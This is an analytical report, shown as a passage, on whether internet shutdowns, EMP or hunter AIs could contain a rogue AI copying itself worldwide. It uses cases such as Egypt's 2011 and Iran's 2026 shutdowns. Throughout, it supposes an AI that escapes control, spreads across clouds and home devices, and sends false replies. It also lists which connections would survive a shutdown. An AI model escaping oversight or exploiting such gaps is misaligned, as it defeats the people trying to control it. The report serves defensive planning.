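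The model is six years old and does not show whether the surviving links could carry the extra traffic. It also assumes normal commercial rules, under which a network does not carry traffic between two others unless one of them pays it. Two home internet providers might therefore lose contact with each other but still reach Google. If the Tier 1 carriers withdrew, many people could lose contact with each other while most of them stayed connected to the clouds, where copies of a rogue AI could be running on rented machines.

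The cloud companies would therefore have to withdraw their routes too. That may be easier than the rest, since all four are American. The remaining networks could still start carrying each other's traffic, and many would want to, because their customers would demand a connection. On 5 December 2026, the global routing table contained 79,972 autonomous systems, of which 11,244 were already carrying traffic for other networks, according to a weekly count posted to a mailing list of RIPE, a forum for network operators. Vermeer's figure for the total is about 200,000.

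Revoking digital certificates would be a more centralised way to cut off networks, but it would depend on BGPsec, a security system that hardly anyone uses. Five regional registries hand out internet addresses and issue certificates that networks can use to check routing messages. Under BGPsec, networks would reject routes from any carrier whose certificate a registry had revoked. In a 2022 survey of companies that had joined a routing-security scheme, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version of BGPsec.

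A simpler check is much more common, and about 71% of the routes in the December count had a valid signed record. But if a registry deleted such a record, most networks would treat the route as unchecked rather than forged, and would keep using it.

### Turning off the root name servers

The Domain Name System has a clearer centre. When a computer looks up www.example.org for the first time, it queries a root server to find which machines handle names ending in .org. Those machines direct it to the ones for example.org, which return the numerical address. A computer at the internet provider usually does this for the customer and saves the answers for next time.

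Each of the 13 root servers is an address shared by many machines in different places. Twelve organisations operate nearly 2,000 of these machines, called instances, around the world. Nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore thinks turning off the root servers might be more practical than withdrawing routes. All twelve operators would have to agree, and each would have to stop all its instances, including those in other countries.

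Few people would notice at first, because providers would still have saved answers telling them where to find .com, .org and the rest. These answers normally remain valid for two days, so if providers had saved them at random times, half would have expired after one day and all after two. Vermeer similarly expects most lookups to fail after about a day.

Providers could avoid even that by using their own copy of the file that the root servers hand out. The file is public, is only a few megabytes and changes slowly. Some network administrators already keep a copy, and others could get one from them. The servers for .com and .org would still work, so a provider with the root file could look up names as usual.

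Numerical addresses would still work, because the equipment that forwards traffic doesn't use names. As Vermeer points out, names exist for people's convenience, and a capable AI could keep a list of addresses.

*The Internet Runs on Names* (Huston and Zhang, 2026) shows that large internet services now depend on domain names to work at all. When Huston and Zhang looked up the website of Australia's national broadcaster, the numerical address was valid for only eight seconds. The company that delivers the site's pages picks a suitable machine for each visitor, so the address can change from one request to the next. Websites also prove their identity with certificates tied to their names, and cloud services use names to find each other.

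Losing domain names might hinder an AI that relied on ordinary cloud services, but not one whose copies contacted each other by IP address. In either case, people would lose banking, email and most websites. Turning off the root servers is one of the easier shutdowns to organise, but it seems a poor choice because it would take effect a day late and probably harm the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself.

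### Disconnecting exchanges and cables

A more thorough shutdown would disconnect the equipment itself. Exchange operators would turn off the switches that join networks together, cable companies would turn off their equipment where undersea cables come ashore, and data-centre staff would unplug private links. An AI's intelligence would be less of an advantage against this kind of shutdown. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligent AI would have to obey the laws of physics, and it could not send data through an unplugged cable.

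But there are many cables to unplug. When Vermeer checked in mid-2025, one directory listed more than 1,000 internet exchange points with at least two connected networks, and the Internet Society counted more than 1,500. There were also more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it physically impossible to do this fast enough to be useful.

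Disconnecting the most important sites would be more realistic. A few internet exchanges, in cities such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and São Paulo, carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. Vermeer thinks turning off the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic.

Recent measurements suggest that the physical internet is more concentrated than it looks. Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, studied 68 cable systems on twelve routes between continents. Depending on the route, between 31% and 100% of the possible pairs of cables came ashore within a single coastal zone with a radius of 25 kilometres. They also found that a single campus in Marseille housed 18 of the 47 large network operators in their sample. They were concerned that one storm or anchor may be able to break both a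 customer's main cable and the backup they pay for, but the same concentration would also reduce the number of places that a deliberate shutdown had to reach.

Cutting power to a city's internet exchanges would take more than one switch. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how power failures affect internet connections, found that networks connect in 30 buildings within 10 kilometres of one site in Frankfurt, and in 19 around a site in Amsterdam. The buildings in each city are near several electrical substations. Large exchanges spread their equipment across buildings so that no single failure can stop them.

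Disrupting most internet traffic would not necessarily disconnect most networks. Much of the traffic is video, and a network that could no longer stream films might still be able to send messages worldwide. When a big exchange closes, the networks that used it reroute their traffic where they can, over routes that may be slow and crowded but still work. Vermeer expects that even turning off every exchange in the world would probably slow internet traffic without stopping it.

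He thinks a prompt physical shutdown would require rebuilding parts of the internet with disconnection in mind. *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) suggests that one way to do this would be to fit important equipment with simple mechanical circuit breakers that cut the power automatically in an emergency. The breakers would have no internet connection, so an AI could not reach them over the network.

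The breakers would have to sit between the computers and their backup batteries, or the batteries would keep the computers running. Automatic tripping seems the weakest part of the idea, because it relies on an emergency signal, and a false one could cut off a whole country. Breakers that people tripped by hand on a verified order would be slower but much safer.

### Private links and satellites

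Many of the internet's most important connections bypass public exchanges. Large companies run their own cables between their data centres and connect directly to the networks that serve their customers. Arnold and colleagues reported that by 2020 the cloud companies together owned or leased about half of the world's undersea cable capacity. If an exchange operator turned off the public switches, these private links would keep running, including some in the same building.

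Private links would be easier to shut down in one respect, because a few companies own a large share of them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft could disconnect many of these links themselves. But they also use the links to manage their data centres, so they might lose the ability to find and stop copies of the AI on their own machines. To keep that ability, they would need staff in each building or a separate emergency network.

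Satellites are a bigger gap in the plan. Vermeer mentions them as another connection that would survive, but doesn't examine how anyone would shut them down. SpaceX's Starlink, by far the largest satellite internet service, had more than 9,000 satellites and more than 9 million customers by the end of 2025. Many of its satellites pass data to each other by laser, so traffic can cross an ocean without using an undersea cable.

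Starlink would in one way be easier to turn off than the rest of the internet, because a single American company controls it and can already block service in particular countries. But turning it off would not affect the networks China is building, or older satellites in higher orbits that belong to companies and governments in many countries. Officials would also be reluctant to do this, because after a cable shutdown Starlink would be one of the best ways for hospitals, engineers and governments to stay in touch.

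### Slowing the copies or silencing them

A shutdown that leaves some slow connections could still be useful, because large models take a long time to send over them. The table shows how long it would take to copy three models: a small one with 26 billion parameters, the model from Palisade's replication test, and one with five trillion parameters. As before, the first and last use one byte per parameter.

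| Connection speed | 26 GB | 119 GB | 5,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits a second | 3.5 minutes | 16 minutes | 11 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 35 minutes | 2.6 hours | 4.6 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 5.8 hours | 26 hours | 46 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 2.4 days | 11 days | 15 months |

If a shutdown left each copy only 1 megabit per second, the largest model could hardly spread between continents, but the number of copies of the smallest could still double every three days. A message of 5 kilobytes, or about 800 words, would arrive in 0.04 seconds, so slow connections would do almost nothing to stop the copies from coordinating.

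Slower long-distance links also would not slow copying inside a data centre or a city, where local networks would still run at full speed. A partial shutdown might therefore turn one worldwide outbreak into many regional ones, each of which could keep growing. It would still help by giving regions the AI had not reached more time to fix their security holes, and by letting each government concentrate on its own machines.

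Some experts doubt that a worldwide outbreak could happen soon. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that the smartest current models need "massive data centers just to run them" and that few places in the world could host them (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned the same month that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

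Thickstun probably exaggerates, since 63 accelerators would be enough to run one copy of a five-trillion-parameter model. But to the extent that he is right, there is less need to cut the internet, because people could turn off the data centres instead. A network shutdown would be most tempting against small models on millions of home devices, which are also the ones that could keep spreading over a slow connection.

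The three kinds of shutdown compare as follows:

| Method | Who would have to act | What would still work | Effect on copying | Effect on coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw backbone routes | Tier 1 carriers in many countries | Direct links between other networks, especially to the clouds | Could stop it between many networks | Partial, and probably temporary |
| Turn off root name servers | 12 operators | Numerical addresses and saved names | Little | Little |
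| Disconnect the main exchanges and cables | Dozens of companies | Smaller exchanges, private links, satellites | Would slow it between continents, mostly for large models | Little |

None of these methods would disconnect everyone. Carriers, cloud companies, cable owners and satellite companies might come close if they all acted together, but Vermeer was looking for a method that one government could order at short notice. Slowing the spread of large models between regions is the most realistic aim for now.

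### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. In 1962 an American test called Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, well over 1,000 kilometres away. In theory, enough of these pulses could destroy the computers running a rogue AI.

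The first and fastest part of the pulse does the most damage to electronics. Its electric field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre at ground level, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire. That could be enough to destroy small components. Above a certain explosive power, a larger bomb does not make the field stronger.

The strongest effects also cover a small area. To produce the maximum field on the ground, a bomb generally has to explode less than 100 kilometres up. The pulse would then reach more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed three-quarters of its maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions.

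The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Suppose that an attack had to cover a tenth of it:

150 million × 10% ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

That would use only about 4% of the American stockpile. But the warheads would need suitable designs and missiles that could deliver them to the right places and heights. They also could not all go off at once, because each explosion changes the upper atmosphere in a way that weakens the next pulse. Nobody knows how long the gaps between explosions would have to be.

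What the pulses would destroy is also very uncertain. A metal-clad building without windows would cut the field inside to about a tenth, so the same short wire would receive 50 volts instead of 500. Concrete and brick give less protection, but still a significant amount. Many modern devices also have parts that protect them from static electricity, which would help to an unpredictable degree. Vermeer thinks we could find out how much damage an attack would do only by carrying one out.

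Data centre buildings often offer good protection. Home electronics may be more vulnerable, because household devices often have long cables, which pick up more energy. An attack could therefore destroy people's telephones, televisions and medical equipment while leaving the most capable copies of the AI unharmed.

A slower part of the pulse could damage power lines and transformers over a wide area. That might stop a data centre, but only once its backup power ran out. Meanwhile, homes, hospitals, water companies and the people trying to remove the AI would be short of power.

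The risk of retaliation is probably the strongest objection. To a Russian or Chinese officer, dozens of American missiles coming to explode overhead would look like the start of a nuclear war. The United States could explain itself in advance, but other governments would have only minutes to decide whether to believe it, and the explosions would cripple their countries even if they did. The attack might therefore lead to nuclear war and famine.

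Vermeer concludes that a nuclear pulse may not be viable, especially worldwide. It is hard to think of a realistic situation in which it would be the right choice. If officials knew which data centres the AI was using, cutting their power would be better than exploding a bomb above them. If they did not know, they could not tell whether the pulse had worked.

### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer thinks specialised AI programs are more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, although nobody has built one for this purpose. He describes two kinds.

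One proposal, from Edward Geist of RAND, is "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to adapt as the AI tried to remove them. Another is a "hunter/killer" AI that would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Such programs could in principle clean up infected computers without destroying them or cutting anyone off. Defenders would also have an advantage in hardware, since a rogue AI might be limited to machines it could break into or rent, while governments and companies could give a hunter/killer AI entire data centres.

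The hunter would have to work quickly. If the number of rogue copies doubled every three days, it would grow by 26% a day, so the hunter would have to delete about 21% of them each day just to keep the number steady. If it deleted half of them every day, a million copies would fall to about one in a month. This assumes that the last few copies are as easy to find as the first, which seems unlikely, and that the machines are not reinfected. To prevent reinfection, the hunter would also have to fix the security holes that let the AI in.

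Releasing one program to remove another has backfired before. In August 2003 somebody released a computer worm called Welchia, which broke into machines infected with another worm, Blaster, then deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix. Welchia caused so much traffic searching for new machines that it disrupted many of the networks it was meant to help. It was a simple program with a built-in expiry date, and one capable of outwitting an advanced AI could do far more damage by mistake.

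A greater danger is that the hunter might get out of control. To compete with a rogue AI, it might need to act without waiting for permission, change its own code and break into computers without their owners' consent. These same abilities make a rogue AI dangerous. Strict limits would make the hunter safer but could also make it lose. Vermeer suspects that it may be impossible to build one that is both strong enough to win and reliably under human control.

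Vermeer would ideally want the digital vermin to have an off switch, so that people could stop them once the crisis was over, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. Nate Soares, who broadly agrees with the paper's conclusions, told Vox that he was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check.

Tools that act less independently might be a better place to start. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a Chinese hacking program called PlugX from about 4,200 American computers, with a court's approval. Investigators had gained access to the server that controlled PlugX, which let them order the program to delete itself. A rogue AI might not obey such an order, but people could still use AI to help find infected machines and write fixes, while deciding for themselves what to delete.

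The measures could also interfere with each other. Vermeer suggests that governments might use AI tools first, then cut the internet to limit further spread, and keep a nuclear pulse as the last resort. With this order, the rogue AI could keep spreading while the tools were running. But if governments cut the internet first, the tools could not reach infected machines and owners could not download fixes. As a compromise, governments could cut the links between regions but leave local networks running, so that each region could clean up its own computers. Each region would need its own copy of the tools, and people who knew how to use them, before the links went down.

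## What national shutdowns and accidental outages show

Nobody has tried to shut down the whole internet, but governments often shut down parts of it. Access Now's *Rising repression meets global resistance* (2026) counted a record 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Many were local or blocked a single service, such as a social network. A few shutdowns over the years have cut off almost an entire country, and they are the best evidence of how quickly a shutdown can work and how much stays connected. Companies have also disconnected millions of people by mistake, and those outages give some idea of how long repairs take.

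### Egypt's five days offline

On 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government ordered a complete internet shutdown. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues reconstructed the shutdown from routing records in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*. At 8 pm GMT, the rest of the world had routes to 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses. Providers withdrew the routes to 236 of these blocks over about two hours, then to about 2,500 more within 20 minutes. By 11:30 pm, only 176 blocks, or 6%, still had routes.

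Withdrawing routes, which Vermeer considered for the whole internet, worked well in Egypt. One provider kept its 83 address blocks online for four more days, possibly because its customers included the stock exchange and the National Bank of Egypt, but it also went offline on 31 January. A few of the state provider's blocks stayed reachable through foreign carriers.

Reconnecting was just as quick. The first routes returned at 9:29 am GMT on 2 February, nearly five and a half days after the main withdrawal, and more than 2,500 were back within 27 minutes.

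Dainotti and colleagues also found that many Egyptian computers, apparently infected with a worm called Conficker, kept sending traffic abroad while Egypt was offline. They used a sensor in California that records traffic sent to unused addresses, much of it from worms scanning for computers to infect. Withdrawing a network's routes doesn't always stop traffic from going out, but it does stop replies from getting back in, so those computers could not have infected anyone abroad.

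A central controller directed other infected computers. They missed the start of a worldwide scan on 31 January, then joined it once Egypt was back online. Copies of a rogue AI might also resume activity after a shutdown if nobody removed them while it lasted.

### Iran's two shutdowns in 2026

Iran's first shutdown of 2026 began on 8 January, also during protests. Traffic began to fall sharply at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45, according to data from the network-monitoring company Kentik (Madory, 2026, *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*).

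This took longer than in Egypt because Iran used a different method. Its engineers left about 98% of the main routes in place, and equipment at the state-owned gateway discarded the traffic instead. This method lets officials choose who stays online, which they can't do with Egypt's because it makes a network unreachable for everyone.

During Iran's January 2026 shutdown, the number of Iranian machines that internet-wide scans could find fell by 98%, from about 935,000 to 19,000 (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026, *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*). That study dates the shutdown from 8 to 25 January, but *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) ends it on 18 January, when a little traffic first returned. Even after the wider restoration a week later, traffic was only about a quarter of its earlier level, and the government still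 blocked much of the web.

The second shutdown began on 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes. Connectivity fell to about 4% of normal, and then to about 1% a day later. In late March, scans found only 10,000 to 11,000 reachable machines. The shutdown lasted 88 days, until 26 May. Libya's shutdown in 2011 lasted nearly six months, according to Madory (2026), in *Iran’s Internet Blackout*, although New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* calls Iran's the longest that any country has recorded.

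Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka were testing addresses in Iran from five cities around the world when service returned in all five tests within the same 18 hours. That day, traffic reached 40% of its highest level of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). By September, Iran had restored international access to its level before the latest restrictions, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*.

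### What kept working inside Iran

Iran can stay offline for months because it has spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, which connects Iranian users to domestic services without using the wider internet. In January the authorities also cut much of this network and many landlines, leaving people almost completely isolated. During the wartime shutdown, most Iranians could use a slow and limited version of the network.

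A domestic network would make a long shutdown much easier to bear, since banks and hospitals could keep exchanging data. But copies of a rogue AI already inside the country could use the network to spread between machines. Cutting foreign links therefore makes most sense before the AI reaches the country.

Some people also kept their international access. Officials and government supporters had special SIM cards, and mobile companies later sold unrestricted "Pro Internet" service to a limited group. Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* shows the approved traffic changing as the government cracked down on people sharing their access. The exceptions still grew, and after several weeks traffic was orders of magnitude higher than in the first ten days of the January shutdown, though still a small fraction of normal.

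As a shutdown goes on, more businesses and officials will have a good reason to ask for an exception, and each exception leaves open another connection that an AI might use.

Satellites also let some Iranians get around the shutdown. Activists had smuggled roughly 50,000 Starlink terminals into Iran since 2022, although owning one was illegal. The government jammed the signals from about 11 January. In some places up to 80% of the data was lost, while other places had little or no trouble. Iranians also downloaded Noghteha, an app that passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth, more than 72,000 times in three days.

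These leaks may not matter much to a government trying to stop protests. They would matter more in a shutdown meant to stop an AI, because even a slow link is enough to pass short messages between copies of the AI and, given time, to send a small model abroad.

### Checking whether a shutdown has worked

Anyone outside Iran who watched only the routing tables would have seen almost no sign of either shutdown, because most routes never disappeared.

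The scans were misleading in a different way. After each shutdown ended, they showed about 3.4 million Iranian machines, 3.6 times as many as before, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that most of these did not exist. Equipment at Iran's gateway was sending identical replies for whole blocks of addresses, including some that no machine can use. The fake replies also increased during the wartime shutdown, which made it look as though Iran was slowly reconnecting.

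Some of the machines that seemed to survive had never been behind the gateway. Several networks listed as Iranian were abroad. For example, the Iranian video company SabaIdea had 5 of its 15 address blocks on a British company's worldwide delivery network, and those stayed reachable.

Officials who ordered a global shutdown would have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. They would need several kinds of measurement from many places, and the shutdown would cut off many of the people taking them. A capable AI might also send false replies on purpose.

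### What the shutdowns cost

The OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that the shutdown cost Egypt $18 million a day, or about $90 million in total, according to Associated Press' *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). The OECD based this estimate on the value of the blocked services, which made up 3% to 4% of the economy, and warned that the long-term cost could be higher because foreign companies might stay away.

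Iranian officials put their country's losses at $35 million a day or more, according to Iran International (2026). ASL19 (2026), a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, quotes a higher estimate of $70 million to $80 million a day, which includes indirect losses. Over 88 days, these figures imply a total of roughly $3 billion to $7 billion. Nobody has published a detailed calculation, so the figures are only a rough guide.

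### Why a few gateways make it easier

Egypt and Iran could disconnect quickly because very few organisations had to act. Egypt had four main internet providers. Craig Labovitz of Arbor Networks, quoted in CircleID's *Egyptian Government Shuts Down Most Internet and Cell Services* (2011), pointed to the country's few cables and the strict government licences that such providers typically need. Egypt's undersea cables all connected to one state-run building, the Ramses Exchange, according to a research summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship.

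Iran has two international gateways. The state telecom company runs the one that carries most traffic, and a research institute runs the other. The government also controls all the major telecom operators, directly or indirectly, so none of them was independent enough to refuse a shutdown order.

Many countries are less centralised. In 2012 James Cowie of Renesys, a network-monitoring company, estimated that 61 countries had only one or two companies with direct foreign connections, while 32 had more than 40. If each company had an independent 95% chance of obeying a shutdown order promptly, two companies would both obey 90% of the time, but 40 would all obey only 13% of the time. One company that refused could carry some of the others' traffic.

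The countries that could disconnect most easily tend not to be the ones with the most AI hardware. The United States has a large share of that hardware, and its many independent internet providers would make it hard to disconnect.

### Facebook locks out its own engineers

A company can disappear from the internet quickly, as Facebook did in October 2021. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command that accidentally disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from each other. A checking tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

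Facebook's name servers were programmed to withdraw their own routes if they lost contact with the data centres, on the assumption that the fault was local. All of them withdrew their routes within minutes, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for more than three billion people.

The mistake was simple, but fixing it took about six hours. The engineers' remote access and many of their internal tools depended on the network they had broken, and the separate emergency network was down too. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed their entry and made the equipment hard to change. Staff then brought services back gradually, because all the traffic returning at once could have overloaded electrical systems and caused more crashes.

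The rest of the internet kept working, so Facebook's staff could at least use other companies' services to talk to each other. Engineers restoring the whole internet might not have that option.

### 8.5 million machines to repair

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

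Withdrawing the update didn't help most of the machines that had already crashed, because they kept crashing before they could download a fix. Someone usually had to restart each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file, and many encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. At 15 minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 years of full-time work for one person. Thousands of technicians worked at once, and after six days 97% of the Windows computers with CrowdStrike's software were back online.

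Removing a rogue AI could take a similar amount of work. Cleaning each machine might take longer than deleting a file, and technicians would have to make sure the AI didn't return. CrowdStrike's customers were also mostly organisations with technical staff, whereas the owners of a million infected television boxes would have to clean them themselves.

The accident suggests a possible defence. Security companies can change software on millions of machines within about an hour, which might be fast enough to block a new worm. But a rushed fix could cause a similar crash, and it wouldn't reach devices that the companies don't manage.

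### Amazon and Cloudflare

On 20 October 2025, two of Amazon's automated programs interfered with each other and deleted the numerical addresses for a database service in Northern Virginia that many of Amazon's other services relied on. Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and some British banks and government websites had problems, although the fault was in one American region.

Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but Amazon's services took about 15 hours to recover fully. The system that starts new rented computers had built up a backlog too large to clear without engineers' help.

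Most rented computers that were already on kept running. A copy of an AI on one of them might have kept running too, but it would have had trouble renting more machines in the region for much of the day. A cloud company could deliberately do the same by refusing to start new machines. This would slow a rogue AI that depended on rented hardware and cause far less disruption than turning everything off.

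Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, had a large outage on 18 November. A database change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare sends to all its machines, making it too big for the software that read it. Staff first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's machines, happened to fail at the same time. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was working within six.

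On 5 December another faulty change affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. This time, staff reversed it within 25 minutes. They knew what they had just changed, and their controls still worked.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Trigger | Time to take effect | Share disconnected | What leaked or kept working | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Government order | 20 minutes for most networks | 94% of address blocks | One provider for four days, a few foreign links | 5.5 days |
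| Iran, January 2026 | Government order | 2¼ hours | 98% of visible machines | Approved users, Starlink | 10 days to the first traffic, 17 to a wider return |
| Iran, February–May 2026 | Government order | About a day to reach its full effect | 99% of visible machines | Domestic network, a growing list of approved users | 88 days |
| Facebook, 2021 | Faulty command | Minutes | All of Facebook's main services | The rest of the internet | About 6 hours |
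| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | Up to 78 minutes | 8.5 million machines, under 1% of Windows computers | Machines without the update | 6 days for most, longer for some |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Conflict between two programs | Minutes | Many services in one region | Most rented machines already on | About 15 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized file | Minutes | Much of Cloudflare's traffic | Sites that don't use Cloudflare | 3 hours for most, under 6 for all |

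The restoration times measure different things. Egypt and Iran stayed offline for as long as their governments wanted, while the companies tried to reconnect as fast as they could.

### From one country to the whole world

The speed of these shutdowns is the most encouraging result. If the number of copies of an AI doubled every three days, it would grow by only about 2% in the 2¼ hours that Iran needed in January. But the Egyptian and Iranian governments already controlled their internet providers, and Iran had practised in 2019, 2022 and 2025. Other governments would probably take much longer to decide what to do and persuade companies to do it.

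None of these shutdowns required many governments to act together. When Egypt reconnected, foreign carriers were still running and could accept its routes immediately. After a global shutdown, carriers would have to restart together, possibly without their usual ways of contacting each other.

The shutdowns also weren't tested against an AI. Iranians tried hard to stay online, but most could do little about equipment at the gateway. A capable AI might try to break into that equipment, or persuade someone with approved access to help. Disconnecting 98% or 99% of a country's machines cuts off most of its people, but an AI's copies could still keep in touch through the remaining 1% or 2%.

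These cases therefore support using a shutdown to protect one country more than they support using one to stop an AI everywhere. A country that the AI had not yet reached could cut its foreign links, much as some countries closed their borders to COVID-19. If that kept out 99% of the copies that would otherwise have arrived, and copies doubled every three days, it would delay the outbreak there by about 20 days. The country could use that time to fix the security holes the AI was exploiting elsewhere, provided it had downloaded the fixes before disconnecting.

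## The cost of a shutdown and the way back

A shutdown can last only as long as people can live without whatever it turns off. If the shutdown ends before engineers have removed the AI, the AI can spread again. The time available depends mostly on whether the power stays on.

### From the first hour to the first weeks

Several past failures show what happens when computers or networks stop but the electricity stays on. When the network of the Canadian phone and internet company Rogers went down for about a day in July 2022, debit cards stopped working across the country and some people couldn't call the emergency services. In May 2021 criminals encrypted the computers of Ireland's public health service. Hospitals went back to pen and paper, and the service took four months to restore its systems. The same month, the American company Colonial Pipeline stopped pumping fuel for about five days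 after an attack on its office computers. The pipeline was undamaged, but thousands of petrol stations ran dry, partly because of panic buying.

A wide shutdown would probably go roughly like this, though the timing would vary between countries:

| Time | Networks down, power on | Power down as well |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | Cash machines, online banking, most card payments and many phone calls fail. Hospital staff lose access to records. | Trains, traffic lights, lifts and most petrol pumps stop. Phone masts run on batteries, typically for a few hours. |
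| First days | Shops struggle to reorder food. Deliveries of fuel and medicine fall behind. | Taps run dry where water needs pumping. Hospitals need diesel deliveries for their generators. |
| First weeks | Many employers can't pay wages. Power and water companies run short of parts and chemicals. | Sewage treatment fails, chilled medicines spoil, and people die of conditions that hospitals normally treat. |

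Grid operators mostly have their own private communication links, so the power could stay on for some time without the internet. But they also rely on outside suppliers, weather forecasts and staff they can reach by phone.

### A day without power in Spain and Portugal

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. As the voltage rose, protection systems disconnected some generators, which raised the voltage further and caused more to disconnect. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the automatic defences worked exactly as designed, but their designers had mainly planned for a shortage of power.

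Cremades, Esandi and Pérez (2025), in *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain’s Payment Systems*, compared the day of the blackout with a similar Monday three weeks earlier. Card payments from noon to midnight fell by 55%, from €757 million to €340 million. The companies that process payments had backup power and kept working, but many shops couldn't open without their tills and scales. Payments at small shops fell by more than 80% at the worst moments. Large shops more often had generators, and some could take cards offline. In an offline payment, the shop's terminal checks the card's chip and PIN itself, up to a limit the bank has set in advance.

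Other ways to pay did worse. Fewer than 4% of cash machines had backup power, and payments through Bizum, a popular phone app, fell by more than 75%. In many areas, phone and internet connections took two hours to return after the power did. A longer blackout would also have drained the card terminals' batteries, which last about a day in normal use.

At least seven people died in Spain, according to *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, including three members of one family who apparently breathed fumes from a faulty home generator. Such counts probably miss many deaths. Officials initially linked six deaths in New York to the August 2003 blackout, but Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated about 90 from the city's death records.

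### What a day might cost the world

Edgar Dunn's *What does the recent loss of 60% of Spain's electricity power mean* cites estimates that the Iberian blackout cost between $900 million and $1.7 billion. Spain and Portugal together produce about $6 billion of goods and services a day, so they lost roughly 15% to 28% of a day's output. World output is about $330 billion a day. If a global power cut did the same proportional damage, its first day would cost:

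$330 billion × 15% to 28% = about $50 billion to $90 billion

A shutdown of networks alone should cost less. The OECD estimated that Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown cost 3% to 4% of the economy, and the same share of the world economy would be $10 billion to $13 billion a day. That is surely too low now, because most economies depend on the internet far more than Egypt's did then.

Both estimates could be badly wrong for a long shutdown. The Iberian blackout lasted less than a day, so people could make up some of the lost work and shopping afterwards. In a longer shutdown, later days would probably cost more as fuel and stocks ran out. Edward Oughton and colleagues (2017) modelled a solar storm that cut off power to two-thirds of the American population, and estimated that it would cost the United States alone $41.5 billion a day, most of the country's daily output at the time.

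### Starting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems have to run before the generators can. Restarting a grid with no outside supply is called a black start:

1. A hydroelectric plant or small gas turbine starts using batteries or a diesel generator.
2. Operators send its power along a line to a larger station, which uses it to start up.
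3. They reconnect customers in small blocks. If they add too many at once, the generators slow down and disconnect, and the area goes dark again.
4. Once several of these "islands" are running steadily, operators match their timing and join them together.

By 3:30 pm on the day of the blackout, Spain had eight islands running, according to Power Peak Digest. But attempts to start islands failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, so operators had to supply those areas from neighbouring ones. France and Morocco also sent power to Spain. Portugal's grid was fully back by 12:22 am and Spain's by about 4 am.

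According to Power Magazine, the work slowed because some of the plants meant for a black start were hard to start, and solar panels that operators couldn't control made the islands unstable. Phone systems also failed at power stations and local grid companies, so the people restarting the grid had trouble talking to each other. The investigators recommended realistic tests every three years, and at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't depend on public phone networks.

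Governments that cut power everywhere to stop an AI would have no powered neighbouring grid to restart from. If they planned the shutdown, they could avoid much of this difficulty by leaving a few power stations running in each region, supplying only their own equipment and some essential customers. This usually isn't possible when a grid collapses.

### Solar storms and the transformer shortage

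Solar storms could cause much longer blackouts. The sun sometimes throws out a cloud of magnetised gas, which disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives currents through long power lines. On 13 March 1989 one of these storms brought down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds. Six million people lost power, most of them for about nine hours.

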